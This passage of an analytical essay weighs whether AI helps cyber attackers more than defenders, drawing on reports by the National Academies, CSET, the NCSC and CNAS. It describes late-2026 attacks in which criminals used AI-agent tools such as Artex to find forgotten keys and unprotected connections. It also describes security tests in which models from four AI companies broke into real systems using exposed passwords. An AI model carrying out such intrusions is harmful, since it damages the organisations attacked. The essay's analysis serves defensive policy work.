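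Garfinkel and Dafoe's model doesn't help these firms, because it treats every flaw the defender finds as fixed. The software's maker may find and patch a flaw while thousands of customers keep running the old version. The patch can also help attackers by showing which part of the code to study. A trailing-edge firm needs someone to install the update and deal with anything that breaks, even though it doesn't have to find the flaw itself or pay for any compute. Slayton (2017) likewise argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that the balance depends heavily on what organisations can do, as well as on technology.

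The US National Academies report *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will benefit attackers more than defenders in the near term. AI can speed up much of an attacker's work, including finding targets and writing deceptive messages. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without interrupting the business, which is harder to speed up. Suppose an attack and a repair each take ten days, and AI speeds up nine days of the attack tenfold but only one day of the repair. The attack then takes 1.9 days and the repair 9.1. More compute won't shorten the remaining nine days of repair if staff spend them testing the patch and waiting for a quiet weekend to install it.

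The same report says AI may favour defenders in the long run, provided they keep investing and work together. One reason for hope is that defenders control the systems attackers have to get through. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one. For example, defenders can arrange their networks as they like and monitor them, while attackers can choose whom to strike and when. Lohn finds no single answer to which side AI will help.

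A summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Lohn works, says that AI could help defenders more than attackers if defenders use their ability to impose delays. A limit on login attempts is one example. An attacker with a stolen password database can test guesses on their own computers as fast as the hardware allows. If the attacker has to use the real login page, and the page accepts ten guesses a minute, a million guesses take 69 days however much compute the attacker has. CSET adds that this advantage requires reliable AI and defenders who keep up with the faster discovery of vulnerabilities, and that neither is certain.

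### Clear signals for attackers and live systems for defenders

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, gave an explanation for the attackers' advantage that doesn't depend on a difference in compute. Martin (2026) summarises his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, so the AI can try something, see the result and try again. Defensive work often has no such signal. If nothing bad happens after a company changes a firewall rule, the rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

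Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker may lose nothing when an exploit fails, while a bad patch can cut off everyone who works from home. Chismon therefore thinks a person must consider and take responsibility for each defensive action. This limits how far a company can automate its defence, even if it has as much compute as the attacker. The NCSC suggests judging each use of automation partly by how much it could affect and whether staff could reverse its effects. Summarising threat reports for analysts is a safer first use than letting AI change a live network.

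Chismon's argument applies much less to a company searching its own code before release. The company can run an exploit on a test copy, as A1 does with smart contracts, and get the same clear signal as an attacker. A fix that breaks the program won't affect customers, because none of them are using that version yet. The company still has to check that the fix hasn't damaged anything else, but it has time to run automatic tests. AI should therefore help software makers more readily than the organisations that have to keep the software running.

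CNAS also argues that attackers who don't mind collateral damage can use AI that sometimes fails badly, while defenders can't. Better models might narrow this gap by making fewer mistakes, but a company couldn't work out which interruptions its business can tolerate just by adding compute.

### Attacks in late 2026

In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, much of it originally written for security testing. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

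The NCSC said these tools made attacks faster and cheaper. The tools also search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures, which fits Chismon's point about clear signals. But the agency had not seen attackers exploit any new kinds of weakness, and it said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Attackers typically got in through a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between programs, which an AI agent can find in minutes.

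These attacks fit the warnings about poorly defended organisations better than they fit a race to find zero-days. The attackers didn't need a frontier model or a large token budget, and their victims could have stopped most of the attacks without AI. Cheaper compute still helped the attackers by letting them look for neglected weaknesses in many more places. When models from four AI companies got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them also used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

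In early November, officials pointed to a surge in the flaws that software companies were finding and fixing with the help of AI, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. That would be expected if defenders were finding the flaws first, but it could also mean that attackers still had enough easier targets or had not yet caught up.

The attacks the NCSC described were easy to detect because the tools generated a lot of suspicious activity, but the agency warned that future tools might be quieter. Its evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed, so it may understate how often attackers already use stealthier methods or zero-days.
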